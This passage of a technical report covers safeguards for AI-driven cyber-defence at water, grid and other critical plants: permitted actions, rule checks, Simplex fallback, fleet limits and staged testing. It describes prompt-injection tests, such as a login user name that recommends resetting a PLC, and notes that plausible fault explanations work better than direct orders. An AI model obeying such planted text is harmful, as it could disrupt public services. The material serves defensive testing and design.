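The best fallback depends on how quickly the process becomes dangerous, what an interruption does to the people who depend on it, and how long a restart takes. At a waterworks, for example, the chlorine pump and the inflow have to stop together, because if only the pump stops, the town receives undisinfected water.

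The difficulty of restarting a pipeline is a major consideration in deciding what it should do when the AI fails. The Colonial shutdown led to a state of emergency affecting 17 states, according to TechRepublic's *Industrial Systems Under Siege*. A gas network that loses pressure can be even slower to restore, because crews may have to visit each building to turn off the supply and later relight the appliances.

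Engineers would have to adapt these choices to each site. All four depend on separate equipment that enforces safety limits whether or not the AI is working.

| System | If the AI fails | If conventional control fails too | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water dosing | The PLC doses chlorine in proportion to the flow, within fixed limits | Stop dosing and inflow together, and supply the town from the tanks | Both too much and too little chlorine can make people ill, but stored water gives the staff some hours for repairs |
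| Substation breaker | It holds its last state, and protective relays still open it for electrical faults | Backup relays open it or the breakers around it if there is a fault | Opening it needlessly cuts off customers and may overload other lines, but an uncleared fault can destroy equipment |
| Hospital network | Listed connections between clinical systems carry on, and everything else stops | Staff use paper records and equipment that works without the network | Losing test results or drug records delays treatment, while a fully open network lets ransomware spread |
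| Gas pipeline | Local controllers hold a reduced pressure, with the office network disconnected | Crews work the valves by hand, and pressure limits shut any section that becomes unsafe | Gas stored in the pipe usually gives crews time to act, and a full stop can take days to reverse |

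## Limiting what a wrong decision can do

A watchdog can detect an AI that has stopped working, but not one that runs normally and makes a wrong decision. If the AI pipeline at the water plant issues a command to stop the inlet pump when there is no threat, and nobody notices, the harm depends on which safeguards can block or limit the command before it reaches the pump.

Engineers can put seven checks there, in roughly this order. Human approval, where there is time for it, comes on top of them.

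| Check | What it costs | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of permitted actions | No automatic response to a threat that needs an unlisted action | A permitted action at the wrong moment |
| Narrow credentials | More accounts to maintain, any of which may fail when the plant needs it | Misuse of the commands the account allows |
| Fixed-rule check of the plant's state | Milliseconds, plus any real threat whose remedy would break a rule | False readings, outdated limits, and dangers that no rule mentions |
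| Confirmation from a separate source | Seconds to minutes, plus threats that only one source detects | A fault or attacker that reaches both sources |
| Rate limit | A second real threat within the hour has to wait for a person | One very harmful action |
| Automatic reversal after a set time | An intruder may get back in when the time runs out | Irreversible harm, and harm done before the reversal |
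| Independent safety equipment | Purchase, testing and some spurious trips | Harm that the equipment does not measure |

### Permitted actions and narrow credentials

For the water plant, the list of permitted actions might have four entries: block a connection that is on a named list, isolate an unknown device, reduce the inflow to no less than 50 m³ an hour, and stop the inlet pump for at most 20 minutes. The software rejects everything else, including commands to load a program onto a PLC, change an alarm limit or edit the list of permitted actions. Such a list is most useful with a language model, which could otherwise send commands that no engineer thought of.

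But the list can't block a permitted action that makes no sense at that moment. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) tested several checks on a simulated grid with 14 buses. A program proposed commands such as opening a line or cutting off customers. In 500 trials that imitated an attack, 421 of its proposals were unsafe. A check of each command's format and numerical range let all 421 through, because every one was a well-formed command of a permitted kind. A filter for signs of prompt injection still let 210 through.

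The list is also software, and an attacker who takes over the pipeline's server can bypass it. The pipeline's account should therefore be permitted to do only what the list allows, which security engineers call least privilege. In Rafy's design, the language model has no credentials for the grid equipment. It sends its proposals to a separate program, and only that program can send commands.

Many PLCs cannot authenticate messages, so the water plant could put a gateway in front of the PLC. The gateway would accept only "slow" and "stop" commands for the inlet pump, and only from the pipeline's address. Somebody would have to maintain and test the gateway, because an expired password would block the response during a real attack.

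### Checking the command against the state of the plant

A fixed-rule check predicts what a command would do and rejects it if the result breaks a rule. Rafy writes the condition for releasing a command as a function G, which is 1 if the command may go ahead and 0 if it may not. Apart from the check of the command's format, it amounts to:

G(x, a) = 1 if f̂(x, a) is in S, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the present state of the grid, a is the proposed command, f̂ is a calculation that predicts the state after the command, and S is the set of states that satisfy every rule. Under the rules, the grid must stay connected, no line may carry more than its rating, generators must stay within their limits, and the command must not cut off too many customers. If G is 0, the program doesn't carry out the command, lists the broken rules, and passes the decision to a person or a separately certified controller.

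This check released none of the 421 unsafe commands, and it typically took 0.18 milliseconds. However, the same calculation had determined which commands counted as unsafe, so, as Rafy points out, the result mainly shows that the software applies its own rules correctly. The proposed commands came from a program set to choose an unsafe one 84% of the time, so the test doesn't measure how often a real language model would do so.

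The more informative test gave the checker wrong information. When the real demand at each bus differed from the measured demand by up to 20%, the checker accepted 5.63% of the unsafe commands. When the lines could carry 20% less than its table of ratings listed, it accepted 30.09%. An outdated table was thus a much bigger problem than inaccurate meters, and it can go unnoticed after somebody replaces a part.

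At the water plant, a rule might let the pipeline stop the inlet pump only if tank 2 is more than half full and tank 1 will still be above its minimum level in 20 minutes. A spoofed level sensor can defeat this rule, because the check and the AI would both rely on the same false reading.

### Confirmation, rate limits and timed reversal

The next check therefore requires evidence from a source that the attacker does not also control, such as a pressure gauge with its own cable. Suppose this source confirms 90% of real threats, and its errors are independent of the detector's. If the detector catches 99% of threats, requiring confirmation would raise the share missed from 1% to about 11%. But if the second source wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, the water plant's three false alarms a day would lead to about 11 wrong actions a year instead of over 1,000.

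The delay from confirmation depends on the second source. A gauge that reports continuously adds almost none, but confirmation could take ten minutes if someone has to walk to a gauge to read it. Confirmation also doesn't help when the threat is real but the response is wrong for it, because both sources would correctly report the threat.

A rate limit reduces the harm from repeated errors. A stuck sensor that triggered a PLC reset every 30 seconds would cause 120 resets an hour. With a limit of one disruptive action an hour, the system would reset the PLC once and then call the operator. An attacker can exploit the limit by provoking a fairly harmless action to use it up, then starting the real attack. Separate limits for blocking connections, resetting controllers and stopping pumps make this harder.

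Automatic reversal undoes the action after a set time unless a person extends the time. If the plant's tank has a floor area of 50 m² and the town draws 90 m³ an hour, mistakenly stopping the inlet pump for 20 minutes lowers the level by 60 cm. Without a reversal, the same mistake at the start of an unattended night could empty the tank. The timer should run in the PLC or the gateway, so it still works if the AI crashes after giving the command.

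Some trains in Great Britain were stranded in 2019 because they could not reverse an automatic shutdown. On 9 August, a disturbance pushed the frequency of the grid, normally 50 Hz, below 49 Hz. According to the energy regulator Ofgem's final report, *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), 29 trains of two related types went into protective shutdown. The frequency was back to normal within five minutes of the original fault, but 22 of the trains could not be restarted without a technician. They blocked the lines into two London stations and were the main reason for the disruption there. The remedy was a software update that lets the trains reset automatically.

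An intruder who knows when an automatic response will be reversed can wait for it, so the reversal should restore only the service. For example, the pump could restart under the PLC's own control while the suspect workstation stays isolated. If the alarm is still active when the time runs out, the automated system may stop the pump again, and repeated stops and starts wear out pumps. A sensible limit is one repeat of the stop before a person has to decide what to do.

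Some equipment should not reconnect on a timer. During the 2019 outage, two British distribution companies reconnected customers before the grid operator told them to, and Ofgem found that this could have jeopardised the recovery.

### Safety equipment that the AI cannot change

The last check is equipment that works regardless of what the AI pipeline does, such as a float switch wired directly to the pump. The equipment is independent only if its settings can't be changed from any account the AI can use or any workstation the AI can reach. The Triton attackers reached their target's safety controllers through an engineering workstation.

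Such equipment protects only against the conditions it detects. A float switch that stops the pump at a high level prevents an overflow, but does nothing when the AI wrongly stops the pump and the tank runs dry. To prevent that, the plant needs a second switch that restarts the pump at a low level. It also needs a way to disable that switch during maintenance, or the pump could start while somebody is working on it.

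### The Simplex architecture

A float switch acts at one fixed height, but when an AI controls a process continuously, engineers can use a more flexible arrangement called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the process, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. A simple controller, which engineers have verified, can keep the process safe but may run it less efficiently. A decision module monitors the process and hands control to the simple controller before the complex one can put the process in a state from which it cannot safely recover.

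Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, which checks a system while it operates instead of proving beforehand that it will always behave correctly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the complex controller can be a human pilot. The same check could therefore protect a plant when an operator makes a mistake or approves a bad proposal.

The switching condition uses two sets of states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the process safe from that state onward. A tank one centimetre below the brim is admissible, but it isn't recoverable if the inlet valve takes five minutes to close. A common method is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the process could move before the next check, and to switch to the simple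 controller when the state leaves this smaller set.

For the top of a tank, the simple controller takes over when:

h > H − v × (T + Δt)

Here h is the level, H is the height at which the tank overflows, v is the fastest possible rise, T is the time the valve takes to close, and Δt is the time between checks. Suppose the 50 m² tank overflows at 5 m and must never fall below 1 m. The inlet can supply 120 m³ an hour, the town draws at most 90, the valve takes five minutes to open or close, and the decision module checks once a minute.

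| | Risk of overflow | Risk of running low |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 5 m | 1 m |
| Fastest change | Rises 4 cm a minute (inlet open, no demand) | Falls 3 cm a minute (inlet shut, peak demand) |
| Movement while the valve turns | 20 cm | 15 cm |
| Edge of the recoverable set | 4.80 m | 1.15 m |
| Movement before the next check | 4 cm | 3 cm |
| Simple controller takes over | Above 4.76 m | Below 1.18 m |

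While the water level is between 1.18 and 4.76 m, the AI can open or shut the inlet freely. If it wrongly shuts the inlet at 3 m during peak demand, the level falls for about an hour, and then the simple controller reopens the valve. The town never loses its supply, whether the error came from a poisoned model, a bad threshold or an instruction hidden in a log. *S3A* (2012) applied Simplex to malware because the plant stays safe even if an attacker fully controls the complex controller.

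The decision module also needs a condition for handing control back to the AI. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be safe and stable first. If the AI regained control of the inlet at 1.19 m, it might shut it again immediately, and the two controllers would take turns moving the valve. The plant could wait until the level reaches 2 m and return control only if the AI's alarm has cleared.

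### What Simplex costs

A wide safety margin restricts the AI even where it might have acted well. Suppose the tank had only a hand-operated inlet valve that took somebody 45 minutes to reach and turn. Under the formula, the AI would then have control only between 2.38 and 3.16 m, a band of 78 cm. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the general problem. Simple switching conditions need little computing, but they depend on an accurate description of the safe region and become overcautious when that description is restrictive.

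A less cautious test evaluates the AI's actual command. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a decision module that calculates what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the simple one then took over. With the tank at 4.78 m, the margin test switches to the simple controller regardless of what the AI proposes. The newer test lets the AI start closing the inlet, because the level would then reach at most 4.98 m. It rejects a command to keep the inlet open, because the level could reach 5.02 m.

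Both tests assume a verified simple controller, and for some processes nobody can write one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this requirement. The software checks proposed commands as they arrive and, if a check fails, falls back on a sequence of commands it has already found safe. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of simulated F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. This approach needs more computing at the moment of decision, and it still needs an accurate model of how the aircraft, or the tank, will behave.

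The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The guarantee fails if the decision module or the simple controller runs incorrectly, for example because all three share a computer that malware has infected. *S3A* describes one solution, which is to put the decision module and the simple controller on a separate chip.

Separate hardware doesn't help if the level reading is false. If an attacker makes the sensor read one metre too low, the decision module receives a reading of 4 m when the tank is overflowing at 5 m, and leaves the AI in control. The guarantee also depends on the assumed demand. If fire crews raise the draw to 150 m³ an hour, the level keeps falling even with the inlet fully open, and no controller can prevent it.

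Simplex can also undo a correct response. Suppose the AI shuts the inlet because an intruder has tampered with the chlorine and the incoming water is unsafe. The simple controller responds only to the tank's level, so at 1.18 m it opens the inlet and pumps the unsafe water into the tank. Engineers could add water quality to the safety limits, but then there may be no safe action left, and plant staff have to decide beforehand whether to cut off the supply or deliver unsafe water.

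Most network responses can't be modeled with an equation like the one for a tank, but the same idea works with simple conditions. The decision module could treat a state as safe only if at least one operator screen can reach both PLCs. It would then let the pipeline isolate one screen but not the second.

### When every site is safe on its own

Each of these checks covers only one site. Grid operators hold a reserve of extra generation or storage that can quickly replace lost supply. Suppose the reserve is 1,000 MW and a company has 100 generating sites of 50 MW each, all running the same AI. If one site disconnects for no reason, replacing its output takes 5% of the reserve and customers notice nothing. A fixed-rule check at that site would correctly allow the command to disconnect.

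If 20 sites disconnect together, they use up the reserve. A 21st brings the loss to 1,050 MW, and the grid operator has to cut off customers or find power elsewhere, even though the check at each site found its own disconnection safe.

If each site wrongly disconnected for one hour a year at a random time, the chance of 21 being off at once would be negligible. But a common cause, such as a bad update or a false data feed, could disconnect all 100 sites and remove 5,000 MW. Two large outages, neither caused by AI, show how protective equipment can add to a disturbance in this way.

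### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

At 4:52 p.m. lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The line's protection cleared the fault within a tenth of a second, which should have ended the disturbance. The table follows Ofgem's account and uses the lowest estimate where Ofgem gives a range.

| What the grid lost | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Small generators that reacted to the voltage disturbance | 150 MW | 150 MW |
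| Most of the output of the Hornsea 1 wind farm | 737 MW | 887 MW |
| A steam turbine at the Little Barford power station | 244 MW | 1,131 MW |
| Small generators that reacted to the fast fall in frequency | 350 MW | 1,481 MW |
| Changes in supply and demand that nobody could trace | 100 MW | 1,581 MW |
| A gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 MW | 1,791 MW |
| A further net loss as the frequency reached 49 Hz | 200 MW | 1,991 MW |

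The grid operator had 1,000 MW of reserve, and the power lost in the first second already exceeded that. When the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, an automatic scheme cut off about 1.15 million customers, which stopped the fall. Supply was back everywhere within 45 minutes.

The small generators in the fourth row disconnected because of a setting meant to detect when their local network had separated from the main grid. On older units, a frequency change faster than 0.125 Hz a second triggered this setting. The frequency changed that fast that afternoon because the grid had lost large generators, although the local networks were still connected. Ofgem says these units tripped "unnecessarily". Each one that tripped also made the frequency fall faster, the same condition that set off the others. Ofgem estimates that the grid lost 1,300 to 1,500 MW of small generation across the whole event, possibly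 more than it lost from the large power stations.

The steam turbine had three independent speed sensors, and its control system shut it down when they disagreed by more than the permitted amount. Nobody established why they disagreed, though Ofgem's preliminary view was that the lightning fault had affected the readings. Independent sensors can therefore disagree during a disturbance, which is when a needless shutdown does the most harm.

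The emergency scheme worked less well than it should have. The companies cut off 892 MW of demand, net of local generation, but demand on the national grid fell by only 350 MW. About 550 MW of small generation was apparently lost as well. Some of the units the scheme disconnected were supplying the reserve. The providers of the fastest reserve had also supplied 17% less than required, so a plan that relied on the full 1,000 MW would have been too optimistic.

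The *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by ESO, the grid operator, gives a lower total loss of 1,691 MW just before the scheme acted and leaves out some of the losses that Ofgem counted. The totals differ partly because neither ESO nor the local network companies measured small generators' output in real time. An operator can't allow for automatic disconnections it doesn't know about.

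### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout was much larger and spread through voltage instead of frequency. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single root cause. Voltage on the Spanish grid was rising just after 12:32 p.m. Many generators were absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that does no useful work but affects voltage, which helped hold the voltage down. When a generator disconnected to protect itself from high voltage, this absorption stopped, the voltage rose further, and more generators reached their limits.

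At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, cutting 355 MW from the grid. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 MW near Badajoz, then 928 MW across several provinces within about two seconds. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the total at more than 2,500 MW in roughly 78 seconds, including smaller losses. More than 50 million people lost power, and some areas of Spain didn't get it back for 16 hours.

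The expert panel found that many protection settings violated the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Some generators disconnected below the voltage they were required to withstand, and others disconnected without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten trips violated the requirements. Even correct settings would have left little margin, because Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age.

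Automatic load shedding then worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because it cuts demand when frequency falls and the problem was voltage. Rafy's grid check has a similar gap, since it calculates the flow of useful power but not voltage. It also tests commands one at a time, so it could approve every disconnection in such a cascade.

The blackout also supports the case for some automation. Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but 42% of their capacity was not connected at 12:32. Operators had to connect them by hand and did not have time. The panel recommended controlling them automatically. That kind of automation pushes the grid back towards normal, whereas an AI that disconnects its site on suspicion of an attack protects that site and leaves everyone else to deal with the problem.

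### Shared AI models as a common cause

In both outages, many machines reacted alike because they had similar settings and experienced the same disturbance. Copies of one AI model would also react alike, and they would share every flaw in the model. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, warns that compromising one widely used model, or something in its supply chain, could affect many infrastructure operators at once. It also describes "protective system paradoxes", in which defensive AI amplifies a disturbance because an attacker exploits its decision boundary or neighbouring systems react to one another.

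Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this is thin. Of the 226 sources they reviewed, they could use 157 on new attack and defence capabilities but only 23 on failures that spread between systems. These counts don't measure how often attacks or failures happen, and the review offers no measured case of a cascade that AI set off. CISA and its partner agencies also list cascading failure from more tightly coupled actions as a risk but give no example.

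The mechanism is still well supported, because the grid outages showed the reaction of many machines and CrowdStrike's 2024 update showed the shared software fault. But nobody has observed the two together, with AI making the decisions. For actions that are risky or hard to reverse, Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which the AI has limited permissions, a way to undo its actions and a predictable fallback. That covers most of the checks above, but each site would still apply them separately.

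### Limits for a whole fleet

A group of sites needs a limit of its own. If R is the reserve, D is the largest ordinary loss that the reserve must still be able to cover, and P is the power lost per site, the number of sites that may disconnect at once is:

N = (R − D) ÷ P, rounded down

A reserve of 1,000 MW can cover the loss of 20 sites of 50 MW each if none of it is set aside for other faults. If the grid must also survive the loss of a 500 MW power station, the reserve can cover ten sites. If the reserve then delivers 17% less than promised, as the fastest reserve did in 2019, 330 MW is left for the sites, enough to cover six.

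A coordinator can enforce the limit by issuing permits, which each site must obtain before it disconnects and return afterwards. This adds a short delay, and with a limit of six, a seventh site can't disconnect automatically even if its threat is real. An attacker could use up the permits by triggering false alarms at six sites, or could attack the coordinator. The operator also has to decide what happens when the coordinator doesn't respond. Staying connected is usually the better default for a suspected intruder, but equipment that prevents a fire or an explosion should never need a permit.

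A simpler version has no coordinator. The company authorises six of its 100 sites to disconnect automatically and gives the others a smaller response, such as cutting the link to the office network while the generator keeps running. This limit holds even if a connection is lost, but it gives most sites less protection. It also covers only one company, and several companies drawing on the same reserve could each set a limit that looks reasonable but together exceed the reserve. The grid operator therefore has to divide the total among them, and to do that it needs to know which sites can disconnect automatically and how much power each would take away.

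Staggering the disconnections limits how fast sites go offline rather than how many do. If each of the 100 sites waits for a random time of up to 20 minutes, about five will disconnect each minute. A grid operator who needs two minutes to notice and order a halt would lose about ten sites, or 500 MW. Without that order, all 100 sites would still disconnect within 20 minutes. Staggering also makes a site with a real intruder wait ten minutes on average, which may be too long when an attacker can reach the control network in 16 minutes.

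Timed reversal needs staggering as well. If all the sites disconnect together and have the same 20-minute timer, up to 5,000 MW will come back at once, possibly onto a grid that is still recovering. The Iberian panel similarly asked for clear rules on reconnecting small solar generators, because too many returning early can bring down a newly restored part of the grid.

Using different models reduces the number of sites that share a flaw. With five models and 20 sites on each, one faulty model could still remove 1,000 MW, the whole reserve. With six models, each needs to run at most 17 sites, which limits the loss from one model to 850 MW. Meeting the limit of six sites would take 17 different models, which no company could maintain properly. Even models that share no flaw can respond in the same way to the same lightning strike. Using several models is therefore worthwhile where it adds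 little cost, but the cap has to be the main limit on losses.

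## Testing the system and withdrawing its authority

Engineers can calculate most of these limits without running the pipeline, but they have to test whether it stays within them and decide in advance when to withdraw its authority. CISA and its partner agencies recommend testing first on infrastructure built for that purpose, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then at the live plant. Six stages make sense for automatic responses, because a pipeline can run at a live plant for months before it has any power to act.

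| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: a program imitates the network and tanks | Failures across thousands of attacks, including very destructive ones | Problems that the simulator leaves out |
| Emulation: real software runs on virtual machines | False alerts, delays and disruption to users | How pumps and valves react |
| Hardware in the loop: real controllers run a simulated process | Timing errors, failed restarts and misread commands | Worn valves, local habits and the site's own traffic |
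| Parallel running: the pipeline reads live data but cannot act | How often it would act wrongly in ordinary operation | What its actions would have done, and how it handles attacks that never came |
| Approval mode: a person confirms each action | Whether operators can tell good proposals from bad ones | What happens when nobody checks |
| Automatic action: one reversible response at a time | Whether staff notice and reverse a wrong action | Rare failures, possibly for years |

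### From simulation to hardware

Simulation lets engineers try attacks that would wreck real equipment. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) tested a defence on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard benchmark that simulates a chemical plant, and then on a small working water treatment plant with real hardware. The second test was necessary because a defence can exploit a simulator's simplifications unnoticed. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which success rates were as low as 66% when trained defenders moved from simulation to emulation.

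Simulations often leave out ordinary users. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that an agent trained without them may learn to defend a network well while badly disrupting normal traffic. In their trial, Nyberg and colleagues trained agents in simulation and then ran them, along with a fixed heuristic, in an emulated network of 37 machines for 134 two-hour episodes. In some episodes, simulated staff sent emails and opened files, which roughly doubled the rate of false alerts, from 1.7% to 3.3% per type of attack step in each 30-second interval.

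The table gives the average score of each defence with these users present. The score combines the harm from the attack and the disruption from the response, so lower is better. One attacker went almost directly to a payroll server, while the other explored widely.

| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No response at all | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed heuristic | 9,525 | 12,157 |
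| Agent trained on perfect alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with 1% false and 1% missed alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the direct attacker, doing nothing led to smaller losses than any of the automatic defences. The first agent kept the attacker out better than the second, but it shut down so many machines that its total losses were higher than those of the second agent and even the heuristic. Training with deliberately faulty alerts helped a great deal. Only five people took part as operators. The losses were weighted for a network where availability mattered most, but a plant's priorities are similar. Nyberg and colleagues call their approach "still far from being practical", mainly because of its sensitivity to false alerts. Any plant's test should include a defender that does nothing, since an automatic defence can stop every attack and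 still leave the plant worse off.

Emulation also has gaps. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) compared existing industrial test beds and found none that fully recreated both the office systems and the OT network. Most of the physical test beds also lacked system logs, the records kept by individual computers, so they would be of little use for testing a language model that reads those logs. Le and Stadler's two-tank replica has not yet reached the hardware stage.

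Testing on real controllers matters when a delay of seconds could change the outcome. In the overflow attack that Abbas and colleagues staged, the PLC checked its alarms too slowly for the inlet valve to close in time. A simulation in which every command took effect at once would not have shown this delay. CISA notes that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects don't need modelling, so they suit a test of blocking laptops better than a test of stopping pumps.

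### Running in parallel with no power to act

In parallel running, the pipeline receives live data and records what it would have done, but it cannot send commands. A one-way link is the surest way to arrange this, because even a compromised model could not reach a PLC through it. CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI a standing connection back in.

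Staff compare each proposal with what was happening at the plant. They should count a run of identical proposals as one, because repeated false alarms often have the same cause. The pipeline does not affect the process during the test, so the record does not show how the tanks would have behaved after a reset.

The trial should last long enough to include the events most likely to cause detection errors, such as firmware updates, a PLC replacement, tank cleaning and peak summer demand. At many plants this takes a year. Staff can shorten the trial by doing maintenance early or replaying recordings of past maintenance, but a recording made before the latest equipment change may no longer match how the plant behaves.

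### Approval mode, then one response at a time

Approval mode tests the operators as well as the pipeline. If the pipeline proposes only three actions a month, operators get little practice and their supervisor learns little about their judgement. The supervisor can deliberately add wrong proposals, such as resetting a PLC whose tank is plainly normal, and have the gateway discard the command if somebody approves it. If operators approve five of 20 such proposals, the approval step gives little protection, and their approval of the pipeline's real proposals is weak evidence that those were right.

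The first automatic response should be narrow and easy to undo, such as blocking an unknown device at the water plant for ten minutes. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide for organisations that run essential services, describes a useful acceptance test. The protection has to take effect and notify somebody, and then the person named to reverse it has to undo it. Staff also repeat an everyday task to confirm that the service still works. The guide's example is a customer paying a bill. At the water plant, an operator could change tank 2's target level from the HMI.

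Each further response should go through approval mode separately. Staff should also test it together with the responses that are already automatic, because actions that are safe alone can cause harm together. For example, blocking a connection and isolating one HMI could together leave the operator with no view of either tank.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the pipeline has made 300 proposals and none was wrong. If the true rate of wrong actions is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run satisfies:

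(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The rule of three closely approximates p as 3 ÷ n, which is 1% for n = 300. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

| Clean trials | Time needed at three a month | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
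|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 months | 28% |
| 36 | 1 year | 8% |
| 300 | 8 years 4 months | 1% |
| 3,000 | 83 years | 0.1% |

A single wrong action raises the limit for 300 trials from 1% to about 1.6%, and the plant would then need about 470 trials to get back to 1%. Counting every 30-second window as a trial would give about 260,000 trials in three months, but even if none led to a false proposal, the true rate could still be as high as one a month.

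The rule also requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains. A model update can change that probability, so trials of the old version are weak evidence about the new one. The assumption also fails when an attacker can create the conditions in which the pipeline acts wrongly.

### Faults to inject on purpose

Waiting for real incidents to test the system would take years, so the plant has to run its own tests. Engineers can feed false readings and planted text to a parallel copy of the pipeline that receives real traffic but cannot act. Tests that cut links or replace software should run on the hardware test bed.

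| Test | How to inject it at the water plant | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| One false sensor | Add one metre to one of tank 1's three level readings | The pump keeps running, the pipeline suspends actions that depend on the level, and the operator gets an alert |
| Several consistent false sensors | Change all three levels and the flow readings so that they agree | Any pump stop ends within 20 minutes, and the separate low-level switch still works |
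| Tampered update | Change one weight in the model file, then separately try a faulty model with a valid signature | The signature check rejects the first, and replayed attacks expose the second before it can act |
| Planted log text | Attempt a login with a user name that recommends resetting PLC 1 | No reset without evidence that outsiders cannot write |
| Lost communications | Cut the pipeline's link just after it stops the pump | The watchdog raises an alarm within 90 seconds, and the PLC restarts the pump on time |
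| Unusual but normal operation | Replay a PLC replacement, or raise demand to 150 m³ an hour as in a fire | No disruptive action |

The pipeline may have no way to detect false readings that all agree with each other, so it passes the second test if the limits on its actions keep the harm small. For the planted text, the engineers should try believable explanations of a fault as well as direct orders, since the explanations worked better in the published attacks.

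A pipeline that never acted would pass most of these tests, so each needs a counterpart with a real attack, such as a level that is actually rising while one sensor reads normal. Some attacks should be fast, perhaps at the pace of the 16-minute intrusion that Townsend describes. Others should be slow, like the sensor drift of 8 cm a week, which engineers can replay in an afternoon.

Preparing the attacks takes skilled work. *ARENA* (2026) reports that public catalogues of attack techniques lack the detail needed to replay them automatically, and that attack tools still require a person to supply addresses, passwords and file locations. An AI agent could do some of this work. But NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises using AI for such testing only where actions outside its instructions could not harm critical systems, which rules out running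 an AI attacker on the live plant.

At 20 runs a day, 300 injected tests take 15 working days instead of eight years. But if the engineers give 50 runs to each of the six tests, a test with no failures could still have a failure rate of almost 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% for every test would take 1,800 runs, or about 18 weeks. The runs also have to vary in the starting level, the hour and the size of the false reading, because repeating an identical test 300 times on a predictable detector gives little more information than running it once.

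These percentages apply only to the chosen mix of tests and don't measure the rate of wrong actions in service. Injected tests are much better for finding faults than for estimating how often they will occur, so the plant still needs the record from parallel running and close monitoring of live use.

### What to log

Staff should be able to reconstruct every automatic action from its log. Each entry should record the sensor readings and packet counts as the pipeline received them, the time, the score, the threshold, the fingerprint of the model file, the result of each rule check, the command sent and the controller's reply. It should also include readings from an instrument that the pipeline does not use. CISA and its partners add that the AI should have an identity in the logs distinct from those of people and other machines. Without one, staff cannot tell later whether the pipeline or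 an engineer stopped a pump.

A language model needs a fuller log, which should contain all the text it read, its standing instructions, its settings and every tool it used. For a particle filter like Le and Stadler's, the plant also has to save the filter's guesses, because the filter's next decision depends on them as well as on the latest packet counts.

An intruder who controls the pipeline could edit logs stored beside it. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about AI tools for attackers, recommends sending logs to a separate platform that defenders monitor and protect from tampering.

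The FBI's guide suggests keeping login and administrative records for at least 90 days, but 90 days is too short for some attacks on a model. The detector took 91 days to learn a one-metre error from the drifting sensor, so a plant that kept its records for only 90 days would already have lost the first false readings. Six packet counts every 30 seconds come to about 17,000 numbers a day, which a plant can easily keep for years.

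### When to withdraw authority

CISA and its partners tell operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance falls below a safety limit, but leave the numbers to each operator. These might be starting values for the water plant:

| Measure | Return to approval mode when |
|---|---|
| Harm | One wrong action interrupts the water supply |
| Wrong actions | The same response is wrong three times in a month |
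| Sensors | The level sensors disagree (for actions that depend on them) |
| Detector | Its prediction differs from the frozen copy's by more than 10 cm |
| Changes | Somebody updates the model, a threshold, a PLC program or the network layout |
| Records | The log of any action is incomplete |
| Reversal | A timed reversal fails, in service or in a drill |

The limit of three comes from the earlier estimate that a second source of evidence would leave about 11 wrong actions a year, or 0.92 a month. If these occur independently, three or more will fall in the same month by chance about once every 15 months. A limit of four would be reached by chance only about once every six years, but a real deterioration would take longer to detect. Three is the better choice where an operator is always on shift, because a needless return to approval only slows the response somewhat.

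The count should include near misses. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend criteria and severity scores for near misses as well as for actual incidents. If the gateway rejects a command to stop both pumps, residents notice nothing, but the pipeline's error is the same as if the command had gone through.

Software can withdraw authority as soon as it detects one of these conditions, but only a person should restore it. An attacker may provoke three wrong actions to disable the automatic response, so the withdrawal should cover only the affected response. The software should also call somebody in, because approval mode produces no response when nobody is on site. When there is no time for approval, the plant falls back on the float switch or another fixed rule.

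### Who can switch it off

The operator on shift should be able to switch off the pipeline's authority without asking anybody, because a tank could drain before a manager responds. A named deputy needs the same power. The FBI's guide recommends an exercise in which the deputy makes the decision without reaching the usual decision-maker. Restoring authority can be slower and require two people, such as the process engineer and the person responsible for security.

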